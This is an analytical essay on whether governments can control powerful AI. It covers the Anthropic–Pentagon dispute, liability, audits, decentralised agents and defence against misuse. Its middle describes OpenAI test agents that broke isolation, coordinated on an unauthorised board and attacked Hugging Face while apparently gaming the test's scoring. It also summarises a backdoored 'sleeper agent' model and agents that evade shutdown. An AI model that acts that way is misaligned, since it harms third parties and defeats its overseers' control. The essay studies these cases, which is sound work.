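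The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic couldn't tamper with a copy the military already had, but the military would need new versions, and Anthropic would decide how to train them. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was about sabotage and deception, not restrictions a supplier states openly. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

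On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

So far, neither side has yielded on the two restrictions. Anthropic has kept them and lost most of its military business. However, it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in New York on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The government hasn't got Claude on the terms it wanted, but it was able to stop buying it.

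This is weak evidence for the rival premise, because declining to sell something is very different from defying the state. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company would also become a supply-chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection. Anthropic fought back in court, and it is still bound by the ruling it lost. An order under the Defense Production Act would have been a much better test of its willingness to obey, but Hegseth chose the designation.

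The dispute is better evidence about how much the government depends on an AI developer. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. According to news reports in the California court's record, the National Security Agency started using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that is good at finding software flaws, while the Department of War was calling the company a risk. Hegseth could threaten to do without Anthropic partly because, as he told its representatives, he had many other suppliers. In Cotra's scenario, no other supplier would be nearly as good.

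### Whether a state can tolerate a rival

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, thinks Anthropic should have expected a conflict with the US government. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has compared AI to nuclear weapons. Gruber (2026) quotes Thompson's reply that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the American military, the United States "would absolutely be incentivized to destroy that company". Thompson accepts that today's models don't rival the military. But if they are on the way to doing so, he thinks the company building them must accept a subordinate position or the government will try to destroy it.

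In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, the economics writer Noah Smith takes up this argument, claiming in a heading that the nation-state must have a monopoly on the use of force. He sees a fundamental and inevitable conflict between the state and the corporation over who has ultimate power in society. Both writers also care about accountability, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei.

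If Thompson and Smith are right, an AI company will have trouble becoming a state within a state, because the government will move against it while it is still weaker than the government. But even with a strong motive to act, officials may not recognise the danger in time.

In Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*, Dean Ball grants that private companies probably shouldn't set policy for the military, but he objects to how the government acted. He thinks the department should have cancelled the contract and said publicly that it wouldn't accept such terms. Instead, it threatened to destroy a company for refusing a deal, which he thinks gives every other company reason to believe its property is safe only while it does what the government wants.

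Ball's objection is about what the government should be allowed to do with its superior strength, so it is compatible with the claim that a state must be stronger than its companies. The government could have cancelled the contract without losing any military strength. The objection also applies to nationalisation, because a government that can take over any AI company for any reason may be as dangerous as the company.

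Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast about the world's biggest problems, objects that even if Thompson correctly predicts how states behave, that doesn't make the behaviour acceptable (Wiblin, 2026). He also doubts that the US government acted out of fear of a private superpower. A government with that fear, he argues, would regulate the whole industry and ask Congress for new laws. The US government instead singled out Anthropic, the company that had done most to warn it of the danger, and accepted contract conditions from OpenAI that it had called intolerable when Anthropic set them.

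This seems right, and it makes the dispute less reassuring than Thompson's argument suggests. The government showed that it can hurt an AI company that annoys it, but not that it would notice one that stayed friendly, signed every contract and quietly became indispensable.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI systems might also defy their own developer. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, a large group of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

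OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

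The incident shows that hundreds of agents can cooperate on an attack that their developer never ordered. OpenAI also took a week after the attack ended to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. A company that hopes to use AI as a loyal army might therefore find that the AI doesn't follow its orders.

But the agents had almost nothing that an organisation needs to resist a government. They had no income or territory, and apparently no aim beyond the test. They ran on computers that OpenAI could switch off, so once the company knew what was happening, it could deal with them without the police or the army. To become a rival to the state, they would have had to copy themselves onto machines beyond OpenAI's control, pay for the electricity, and keep running after the authorities had found those machines.

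## Rules and sanctions that work without controlling who can build

Anyone with a laptop and some skill can write ransomware, a program that scrambles a victim's files until the victim pays. Governments can't control who learns to program, so they prosecute the attackers, seize their servers and trace the money. The main objection to the LessWrong argument is that governments could treat AI the same way, by responding to what people do with it, what they earn from it and whom they hurt.

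This has worked only partly for ransomware. In February 2024, police from ten countries seized the servers of LockBit, then the most active ransomware gang. LockBit had a new site running within a week, though many of its partners left. Officials later named its leader, but he was in Russia, where they couldn't arrest him. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated in early 2025 that ransom payments had fallen by about a third in 2024. That's a decent result against extortion, but it would be terrible for an offence that can kill a million people the first time somebody commits it.

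### Liability and insurance

Liability law lets a victim sue whoever caused the harm. No inspector has to monitor developers beforehand, because victims bring breaches to light when they sue.

Lawsuits can already cost frontier AI companies a lot of money. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers AI products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A victim has to show that the software was defective but not that its maker was careless, and a court can presume a defect if the company withholds evidence. The directive exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so it doesn't cover a hobbyist who gives away an open-source model.

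A lawsuit can take only what the defendant owns. Suppose a group's carelessness creates a 1% chance of $1 billion in harm, so that the expected harm is $10 million. If the group owns $1 million, the most it can expect to pay is

0.01 × $1 million = $10,000,

and the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to spend more than that on precautions. Large companies have the same problem with large enough disasters. American agencies value a life at $10 million or more when they weigh up safety rules, so a disaster that killed a million people would come to at least $10 trillion, far more than any AI developer could pay.

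In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts charge developers for catastrophes that could have happened but didn't. Suppose an AI system does $10 million of damage, and the same mistake had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $1 trillion. A court could add punitive damages of around $1 billion, the expected cost of that catastrophe. The developer would then pay while it still exists, which it might not after a real catastrophe. But the court would have to estimate the one-in-a-thousand chance, and the two sides' experts could easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

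Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. An insurer has its own money at stake, so it has a reason to inspect. Hartford Steam Boiler has insured boilers since 1866 and sends engineers to check them. The Cosmos Institute suggests that malpractice insurers could do something similar for AI in medicine by charging doctors according to whether they follow their profession's norms. Insurers may also refuse to cover AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. A refusal keeps a developer out of the market if the law requires insurance, but otherwise the developer can operate without it.

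Liability also requires a defendant, which is harder to find when AI agents act on their own and can copy themselves. Arbel, Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, distinguish between linking an agent to the humans behind it and telling one agent apart from another. They propose an "Algorithmic Corporation", which AIs would run and humans would own. It could hold property, sign contracts and go to court, so victims could sue it.

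### Duties on deployment, and people to check them

A government can also set conditions for using or selling AI. These apply to hospitals, banks and companies that offer chatbots to the public, all of which regulators can locate. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's chatbot Grok because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. Within days, xAI restricted the feature. Neither country controlled who built Grok, but both could keep it from customers. They couldn't use such a block to stop somebody from making these images at home with an open-weight model.

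Institutions can apply some of this pressure without a new law. The Cosmos Institute points out that a medical licensing body can refuse to certify practices that use unsafe tools, and that a procurement officer can refuse to buy those tools. It concedes that no number of such bodies would end the concentration of power at the frontier.

The European Union has the strongest powers over developers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, test the models, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion. The EU's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, according to the National Law Review's *EU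 Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

The Commission has had its powers over general-purpose models for only a few months, and its enforcement against technology companies is usually slow. It opened a case against the social network X under a different law in December 2023 and imposed a €120 million fine two years later. The American government responded by barring a former European commissioner and four other Europeans from the United States. A company with no power of its own to resist regulators can therefore still be hard to regulate because a powerful state protects it.

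A company can also avoid penalties by having no offices or assets in the regulator's territory. Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands have fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, more than €90 million in total. Clearview has no office in the EU and seems to have paid little or none of it.

American law mostly requires disclosure. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* observes that leading labs were fairly open about their safety work, but largely by choice and on their own terms, until California passed SB 53 and New York passed the similar RAISE Act. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and bars them from retaliating against whistleblowers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.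 RAISE doesn't take effect until January 2027.

The federal government has relied on promises from companies. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

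Without an audit, governments have to take a company's word for what it discloses. Researchers at the Institute for Law & AI want governments to start building the means to check such disclosures now, before they know which rules they will need. Clark summarises their plan, "radical optionality", in *Import AI 456*. Companies would publish some information and report more privately to an agency, and third parties would check whether it's true. Governments would protect whistleblowers and pay for more technical staff. The researchers accept that private auditors can help, but think governments will still need some experts of their own.

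Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees with the recommendations but isn't fully reassured by the claim that such mild powers are hard to abuse. He says a sufficiently motivated government can usually make a power much more forceful than its drafters intended. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes this a reasonable worry.

An audit gives a government time to act while it is still stronger than the company being audited. Audits don't stop a company that is already stronger, and an anonymous group won't arrange to be audited.

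### Banks, cloud hosts and app stores

A regulator can sometimes hurt an offender without knowing who the offender is. *Click Trajectories* (Kirill Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) traced the payments behind junk email by buying the goods it advertised. The senders used huge numbers of hijacked computers and throwaway web addresses, which made them very hard to find. But a handful of banks processed the payments for 95% of the advertised drugs, fake luxury goods and software. A few banks can therefore damage the business more by refusing such customers than investigators can by chasing the senders for years.

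To enforce rules on AI developers, a government needs power only over the companies they depend on. A developer might rely on a cloud company for chips, a payment firm for income, and an app store to reach people's phones. A group that publishes weights needs somewhere to host the file. These companies can find offenders through customer complaints or odd payment patterns, and punish them by closing their accounts.

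Companies can cut off a business without giving it a hearing. In July 2025, the game stores Steam and itch.io removed or hid many adult games, including legal ones, under pressure from payment companies. Cutting off an AI developer could be just as arbitrary.

Sanctions that work through cloud companies, banks and app stores are also easy for some groups to avoid. Somebody who already has a model's weights, owns a few dozen chips and doesn't want money can do without all three. A hostile state has its own banks and data centres. And if one AI company pulled far ahead, the banks and cloud companies might need its AI more than it needed them.

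### Models for sale, and models that obey the law

Cotra's proposals address that last case, in which the police and the army can't do without one company's AI. One option is to keep several companies at the same level, but Cotra points out that this is hard to arrange. A tighter race also leaves less time to make AI safe. She is more interested in two rules for the companies.

One rule would require companies to let anyone buy access to any model they use internally. The leading company would still be ahead in building models, but the government and the company's competitors could use its best AI to defend themselves. An auditor could look for violations by comparing the models on sale with the ones running on the company's chips.

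The company could get round this by charging a price nobody can pay, or by selling a thousand copies while running a million. A more serious problem is that anyone could buy the model, including people who want to break into hospitals. Selling only to governments and vetted defenders would be safer, but it would give the government more power over everyone else. The rule also has to work quickly. If the decisive improvement takes three months, a month of safety testing before each sale gives the company's own staff a third of that time alone with the model.

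Her other rule would require companies to train models to obey the law rather than the company. Companies would also need internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train a model differently. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) argue for training models to obey the law at greater length in *Law-Following AI*. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that would commit crimes for whoever they serve. A human employee may refuse to bug a judge's phone, and a law-following AI would refuse too, preventing the crime without the police having to detect it.

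But a model can't always determine what the law is. Even the three judges who heard Anthropic's case in Washington split two to one after months of argument. A government can also change the law, and a law-following AI in a dictatorship would help the dictator. In a constitutional state, law-following AI can at least restrain officials as well as companies. According to Clark, the radical optionality proposal suggests that governments themselves should "use only law-following AI systems".

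Cotra says that a third party would have to verify compliance with both rules. Verification may be very hard for secret loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. An auditor who didn't know the trigger could test such a model for weeks and find nothing wrong, so auditors would also need to see how the company trained it. Anyone with the weights of an open model can train the obedience out of it.

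| Lever | Whom it addresses | How a breach comes to light | Sanction | Against an anonymous group | Against a hostile state | Against a company stronger than its regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability and insurance | Developers and users with assets | A victim sues, or an insurer inspects | Damages, loss of cover | No | Rarely | Only while it obeys the courts |
| Duties on deployment | Businesses that use or sell AI | Complaints, inspections | Fines, a ban on sales | No | Only for what it exports | Partly, through its customers |
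| Audits and disclosure | Large developers | Auditors, whistleblowers | Fines, publicity | No | No | Can warn others beforehand |
| Pressure on intermediaries | Cloud hosts, payment firms, app stores | Payment records, reports | Loss of service | If it needs them | Partly | If it still needs them |
| Outside sale of internal models | Frontier companies | Audits of chip use, whistleblowers | Fines, court orders | No | No | Only if it starts early |
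| Law-following models | Developers of closed models | Tests, training records | The model refuses, and the developer pays a fine | No | No | Only if it starts early and nobody retrains the model |

### Hu and Rong's two gaps

The anonymous group is the hardest case for nearly all of these levers. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, give the strongest argument that this case could become normal. They study AI that runs on decentralised networks such as blockchains (shared records that many computers keep with no one in charge). They argue that a rule assumes it can be addressed to somebody, that others can see whether this person complies, that some authority has jurisdiction, and that the system changes when the person obeys. Licences depend on these assumptions as much as prison sentences do.

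Hu and Rong use the term "accountability gap" for cases where the authorities have no one to address. Somebody using a false name could download an open-weight model, modify it, rent computers with cryptocurrency and leave it running. Even if the police find this person, they may face an "incapacitation gap", where the person can't stop the system either. Decentralisation can occur in a model's weights, its training, the computers it runs on, the software that turns it into an agent, its identity and its ownership. Hu and Rong think that a little decentralisation in several of these places can make a system impossible to govern from any single point.

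Their main example of the incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, a non-AI program on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes many users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't tell whose money went where. In 2024, a Dutch court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering. The program kept running because its developers had given up the ability to change it.

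The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had no power to sanction the unchangeable parts of the program, because nobody can own or control them and so they aren't property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Veitch (2025) expects something similar of AI in general. He thinks autonomous AI is becoming neither legal nor illegal, because law applies to persons and an AI isn't one. He expects authoritarian states to have the same trouble as democracies. But his claim about legality is too strong for most AI. A tiger isn't a legal person either, and the law makes its keeper pay for the harm it does. The law has difficulty when an AI has no keeper, or when its keeper can't regain control of it.

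Sanctions also made Tornado Cash much less useful for a while, even though the government couldn't stop the program. Hu and Rong themselves cite research showing that the sanctions cut its volume sharply, because intermediaries complied. A mixer hides money less well when fewer people use it, so the sanctions probably made the service worse even for criminals who ignored them.

AI is also harder to run than Tornado Cash, a small program that every full Ethereum computer can execute. A capable AI model needs expensive chips in somebody's building. Hu and Rong's most extreme example is Spore.fun, whose AI agents issue their own cryptocurrency tokens, pay for their own computing and create offspring when their token's total value passes a threshold. There have been five generations. The agents run inside sealed hardware, so even the machine's administrator can't see what they are doing. Hu and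 Rong say the original deployers can't take the agents' money or shut them down.

But whoever owns the machine can unplug it. To keep running, an agent would need another machine ready each time. That may be easy for a small model that can run on a home computer, but it's much harder for one that needs a rack of the best chips. The argument from the incapacitation gap is therefore most convincing for fairly weak AI, though what counts as weak gets more capable every year.

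Giving the AI a legal owner wouldn't solve this problem. As Hu and Rong point out, the Algorithmic Corporation from *How to Count AIs* gives a victim somebody to sue, but punishing the owners doesn't stop agents they can't control.

### Rules inside the protocol

Hu and Rong would instead build rules into the networks that AI agents use. They borrow the philosopher John Searle's distinction between rules that regulate something people could do anyway, as speed limits regulate driving, and rules that make an activity possible, as the rules of chess do. Moving a bishop straight ahead doesn't count as a move in chess. A network's rules could work the same way, so that a transaction that breaks them doesn't go through.

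Two draft standards for Ethereum show how this could work. ERC-8004 creates registries of agents' identities and reputations, and an agent that doesn't register can't build a reputation or be found by customers there. ERC-8183 withholds payment for a job until an evaluator confirms the work, and can block funding for an agent whose reputation is too low. Hu and Rong stress that neither standard is mature or widely used.

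These rules bind only agents that want to do business on the network. An agent that breaks into hospitals doesn't need a good reputation score. It can also move to a network with looser rules, which Hu and Rong list as one of the main risks. Their other big worry is that the people who write the protocols will become powerful without answering to anyone.

Hu and Rong therefore set four conditions. People need a legitimate way to authorise the rules. They also need a way to challenge and change them, such as an upgrade process or an expiry date. The designers must explain in plain language what the rules do and what they trade off. No group, whether programmers or rich token-holders, may use its control of the network to exercise arbitrary power over others. Hu and Rong admit that no existing proposal meets all four conditions.

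The condition that people can change the rules is hard to meet for a system whose appeal is that nobody can change it. Mistakes in permanent rules can't be corrected, but if somebody can change the rules, a government can pressure that person, and the network is no longer beyond the government's reach.

Hu and Rong accept that even if nobody can address the agents, governments can still address the people who build what the agents run on, such as the makers of sealed hardware and the maintainers of the main blockchains. Their paper therefore gives less reason for despair than its first half suggests. Governments would regulate a smaller group of suppliers, as they do with chip controls, and would have to do so before the agents are running.

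### Inspecting one another

A commenter in *What's the short timeline plan?* was about 80% sure that algorithms would put powerful AI in many hands, and later saw some hope in "mutual-inspection contracts". The thread contains no details about these contracts except that they would be decentralised, protect privacy and assure safety, and that AI might help people invent them quickly.

In such a contract, two AI developers could agree on a list of dangerous things, such as weapon designs or a large secret training run, and each let an AI inspector search its computers. If the inspector finds something on the list, it alerts the other developer, and everything else stays private.

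AI has an advantage over human inspectors, who can't forget trade secrets. Lawfare points out that both sides can read a program's code beforehand and check that it won't remember or send anything beyond what the job requires. It describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, the British AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined inspected code together and then ran it on private data from several organisations.

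*Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes a more flexible inspector, an open-source language model that runs inside sealed hardware and carries out only commands that both parties have agreed to. A comment on it suggests using five models from start-ups in five countries and releasing information only by majority vote, so that three would have to collude to leak a secret. The comment also objects that a party could tamper with the data before submitting it, and suggests letting the box query the data centre directly. Even then, the box couldn't search a second data centre that nobody had disclosed.

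Developers might join because each would be willing to slow down if it knew the others had. Insurers or customers might also insist that they join. But the thread leaves out what happens to people who refuse. Members could stop trading with them or treat the refusal as a warning sign, which works only if almost every harmless person joins. Suppose there are a million harmless developers and ten dangerous ones, all of whom refuse. If 90% of the harmless ones join, about one refuser in 10,000 is dangerous, and the others learn almost nothing from a refusal. If all but 100 of them join, one refuser in 11 is dangerous, and it makes sense to investigate every refuser.

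The number of inspections also grows quickly as members join. If each member inspects every other, five companies need 20 inspections and a thousand need 999,000. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, finds a similar pattern in arms control: states inspect each other directly under 95% of treaties between two parties, while 47.4% of treaties with more parties use inspectors from an institution. Once an institution does the inspecting, the arrangement is no longer very decentralised. The number of inspections might matter less for software, because AI inspectors would be much cheaper than human ones.

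The hardest problem is that members can leave. *A path to human autonomy* calls for mutual inspection between states, including of computing facilities, but doubts that peaceful power-sharing can last when one party can gain a lot of power quickly by defecting. A voluntary contract has the same weakness, and its members can't force one that leaves to comply. Mutual inspection therefore looks most useful for a few large developers that know about one another and would rather not race.

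### Which sanctions rest on force

A defender of the LessWrong argument could reply that all of this assumes a government with a monopoly on violence. A court can enforce an award of damages because its officers can seize property, and a company pays a fine because refusing would be worse. The reply is right about liability, legal duties on deployment, compulsory audits and Cotra's rule about selling internal models. A developer can ignore all four if it can keep the court's officers out and has nothing elsewhere for them to seize.

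Pressure on intermediaries also relies on force, but mostly against the intermediaries rather than the developer. American courts could reach the staff and bank accounts of the exchanges that dropped Tornado Cash, so it didn't matter that the program had neither. Insurers, customers and members of an inspection contract can refuse to deal with a developer without any threat of violence. They still need courts to protect their own property and contracts, but a government can provide that protection even if it can't control one AI developer.

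For law-following models and rules in protocols, when force is used matters most. A government may have to compel a company to train its models to follow the law, but after that a model can refuse an illegal order without further enforcement. The company can still retrain the model once it no longer fears the government. The protection lasts longer if other people hold copies of the original model, which is another reason for Cotra's rule about outside sales.

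The reply therefore shows that these measures can't replace the state, but not that they need a state able to overpower every builder. Most of them work as long as the builder needs money, customers or computers from people the state can reach. A small group that has already downloaded the weights, owns its machines and only wants to do harm needs none of these.

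## Defending society once powerful systems have spread

If a group already has a powerful model and only wants to do harm, a government can still try to make its attack fail. The second LessWrong commenter put more hope in this kind of defense than in any rule. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls such work adaptation, which means trying to reduce the harm from AI systems while taking as given which systems exist and who has them.

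### One attack needs no lasting power

Unlike a state within a state, a group planning a single attack doesn't have to survive after the government finds it. It only has to stay hidden until it attacks. In March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground and killed 14 people. Police raided the sect's buildings two days later and arrested its leader within two months. The sect could never have held off the Japanese state, but it was still able to carry out the attack.

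Aum had plenty of money and trained scientists, yet its earlier attempts at biological weapons had failed. Some people worry that AI will give groups like this the skill they lack.

Once powerful AI systems have spread, how much harm they could do depends on the offence-defence balance (the cost of attacking compared with the cost of preventing harm), which varies by technology. Software gives defenders one big advantage, because a company can write a fix once and send it to a billion devices. Nuclear weapons favour the attacker, who can overwhelm very expensive interceptors by building more missiles or avoid them by hiding a bomb in a shipping container.

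The balance between attack and defense also varies by target. A bank with a large security team may gain more from a new AI model than its attackers do, while a small hospital may have nobody who knows how to use the model.

### The risk from many groups

Suppose that n groups could carry out a catastrophic attack. Each has a chance p of trying in a given year, and each attempt succeeds with probability q. The chance that at least one attack succeeds that year is

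1 − (1 − pq)^n.

In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 groups each have a 1% chance per year of attempting an attack, and each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding. The chance of at least one successful attack in a year is then about 39%. Halving the success rate lowers it to about 22%.

| Situation | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 groups, 5% of attempts succeed | 39% | 99% |
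| 1,000 groups, 2.5% succeed | 22% | 92% |
| 100 groups, 5% succeed | 5% | 39% |
| 1,000 groups, 0.01% succeed | 0.1% | 1% |

Halving the success rate of attacks halves the expected damage if a country can recover from each one, but it achieves very little if a single success would destroy civilisation, because somebody will probably still succeed within ten years. Defenders would have to cut the success rate 500-fold to bring the ten-year risk of such an attack down to 1%. Three extra layers of defence could do it if each stopped nine attacks in ten and getting through one layer didn't make an attacker more likely to get through the next.

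The formula assumes the groups' attempts and successes are independent. If every group relies on the same flaw, either nearly all the attempts work or none do. In the extreme case, the yearly risk falls to about 5%, but a bad year brings around ten successful attacks. Groups may also copy one another, which would raise p after the first success.

Chip controls and closed models reduce n. Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance lowers p, for instance through a credible threat of punishment, and defence lowers q. The formula leaves out remedy, which limits the damage after an attack succeeds.

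For example, a criminal might use AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff and steal its files. The company can protect itself without knowing who built the AI. It can make staff contact details harder to find (avoidance), train people to recognise fake emails (defence), and keep some false documents on its servers so that whoever buys the stolen files can't rely on them (remedy).

### Time to prepare

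In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, accepts that AI could soon help terrorists hack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, and that one such attack could kill millions. But she rejects the usual conclusion that the only answer is to keep dangerous models away from nearly everyone indefinitely.

Her reason is that terrorists need only a model good enough for the attack, and such a model gets cheaper to train every year. She compares this to a world where bomb-makers need less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch only the enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

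Toner proposes building defences in the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. She calls this time an adaptation buffer. She supports AI companies lengthening it by holding back new models for a while. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, so that work on defences starts sooner.

The window helps defenders only if they finish before it closes. Open-weight models trail the frontier by about four to seven months in hacking ability, so a hospital that needs a year to replace its software would be exposed for at least five months. The window can also close without warning if someone finds a way to make already-downloaded models much better at hacking.

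Toner admits that her strategy may fail. She is pessimistic about society's chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, because society has much less experience of adapting to machines that are more capable than humans and act on their own.

### Finding software flaws first

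In April 2026, Anthropic tried something close to Toner's proposal with a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview can find flaws in software. Instead of releasing it to the public, the company gave it to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their software first.

Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla used the model on its Firefox browser and fixed 271 flaws in a single release.

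But when Anthropic announced the programme, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired. Volunteers maintain many widely used programs, and they still have to check each report, write a repair and make sure it doesn't break something else. Users then have to install the repair. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 disrupted at least a third of England's hospital trusts, although Microsoft had published the repair two months earlier.

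In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Marius Hobbhahn similarly hoped that AI companies would give their own security teams new models about three months before release, and guessed that this wasn't normal practice. Three months might be enough for an AI company, but WannaCry suggests that many hospitals would need longer.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more optimistic about defending software. They point out that programs called fuzzers, which feed software unusual inputs until something breaks, have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone, including criminals, could download them, but defenders gained more, partly because they had better access to the systems they were testing.

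This is good evidence that defenders can cope with very powerful tools for finding flaws, but weaker evidence that they can cope with AI agents that also plan and carry out the rest of an attack. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the arrival of the internet briefly gave attackers an advantage, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They consider Glasswing important but insufficient, and want help for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices, which can't defend themselves.

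That help may have to arrive quickly. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, reports that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. It also describes an open letter in favour of open weights from more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Supporters of open weights argue that bad people will get such models anyway, so good people should have them for defence. But a free model is of little use to a small hospital that has no one to run it and install the fixes.

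### Making biology less dangerous

The best direct test of whether AI helps beginners do dangerous biology found no clear effect. In a study published in February 2026, the research group Active Site and its collaborators randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models or with only the internet. Participants had eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks relevant to handling viruses. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7% of the internet-only group.

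The people with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though not by enough to rule out chance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.6 times, so AI could have been anything from a slight hindrance to a big help. The participants used models from mid-2025, so we can't infer much from the trial about the models of late 2026.

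The result does fit Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that a biological attack takes much more than information. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can make some of these harder to get without regulating AI.

Companies that make DNA to order are one of the most promising points of defense. They can check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. In 2025, Microsoft researchers and their collaborators reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. The researchers had warned the software's makers before publishing, which gave them time to make repairs. The repaired software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

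Governments have been slower. The Biden administration wrote rules under which researchers with federal funding would buy DNA only from companies that screen their orders. In May 2025, President Trump told officials to revise the rules within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The rules wouldn't have covered private buyers. Nick Bostrom has suggested going further and having a few closely monitored companies provide DNA as a service, instead of letting people buy machines to make it themselves.

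If an attack gets past these barriers, defenders have to deal with a disease, and they can't immunise eight billion people as quickly as they can update software. The first Covid vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, by far the fastest ever. Masks, better ventilation and systems for detecting outbreaks are more useful when time is short because governments can prepare them before anyone knows which pathogen is coming.

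The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts to build resilience to AI "uneven and largely untested". Kapoor and Narayanan partly blame the way American government works. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict an AI company. They think fixing the ordinary process would be better, but a plan that depends on government becoming much more competent within a few months is also risky.

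### The case for controlling the most powerful models

A commenter in an online debate about power concentration argues that defence can't work without restrictions on the strongest models. Future AI might design many kinds of weapon, and defenders would need an affordable defence against every one, because an attacker could choose any weapon that lacked one. The commenter's example is mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things, which immune systems might not recognise. Even if someone found a defence against mirror life, there might be none against swarms of insect-sized drones.

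On this view, bargaining doesn't solve the problem either. Nuclear deterrence works because only a few governments have nuclear weapons, and those governments want to survive. If thousands of groups had weapons of mass destruction, some would want to use them, and others would misjudge their opponents.

The commenter also doubts that controlling materials would work. Uranium is scarce and hard to enrich, but a weapon designed with AI might need only cheap, common ingredients. Stopping such a weapon could require watching every laboratory on Earth, and a government with that much power could restrict the AI instead.

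The commenter concludes that one government, or a few acting together, must keep others from building the most powerful AI. To stop people who have powerful AI themselves, the enforcers would need close to a monopoly on the strongest models. Releasing those models first and hoping for good defences is dangerous because nobody can take a released model back.

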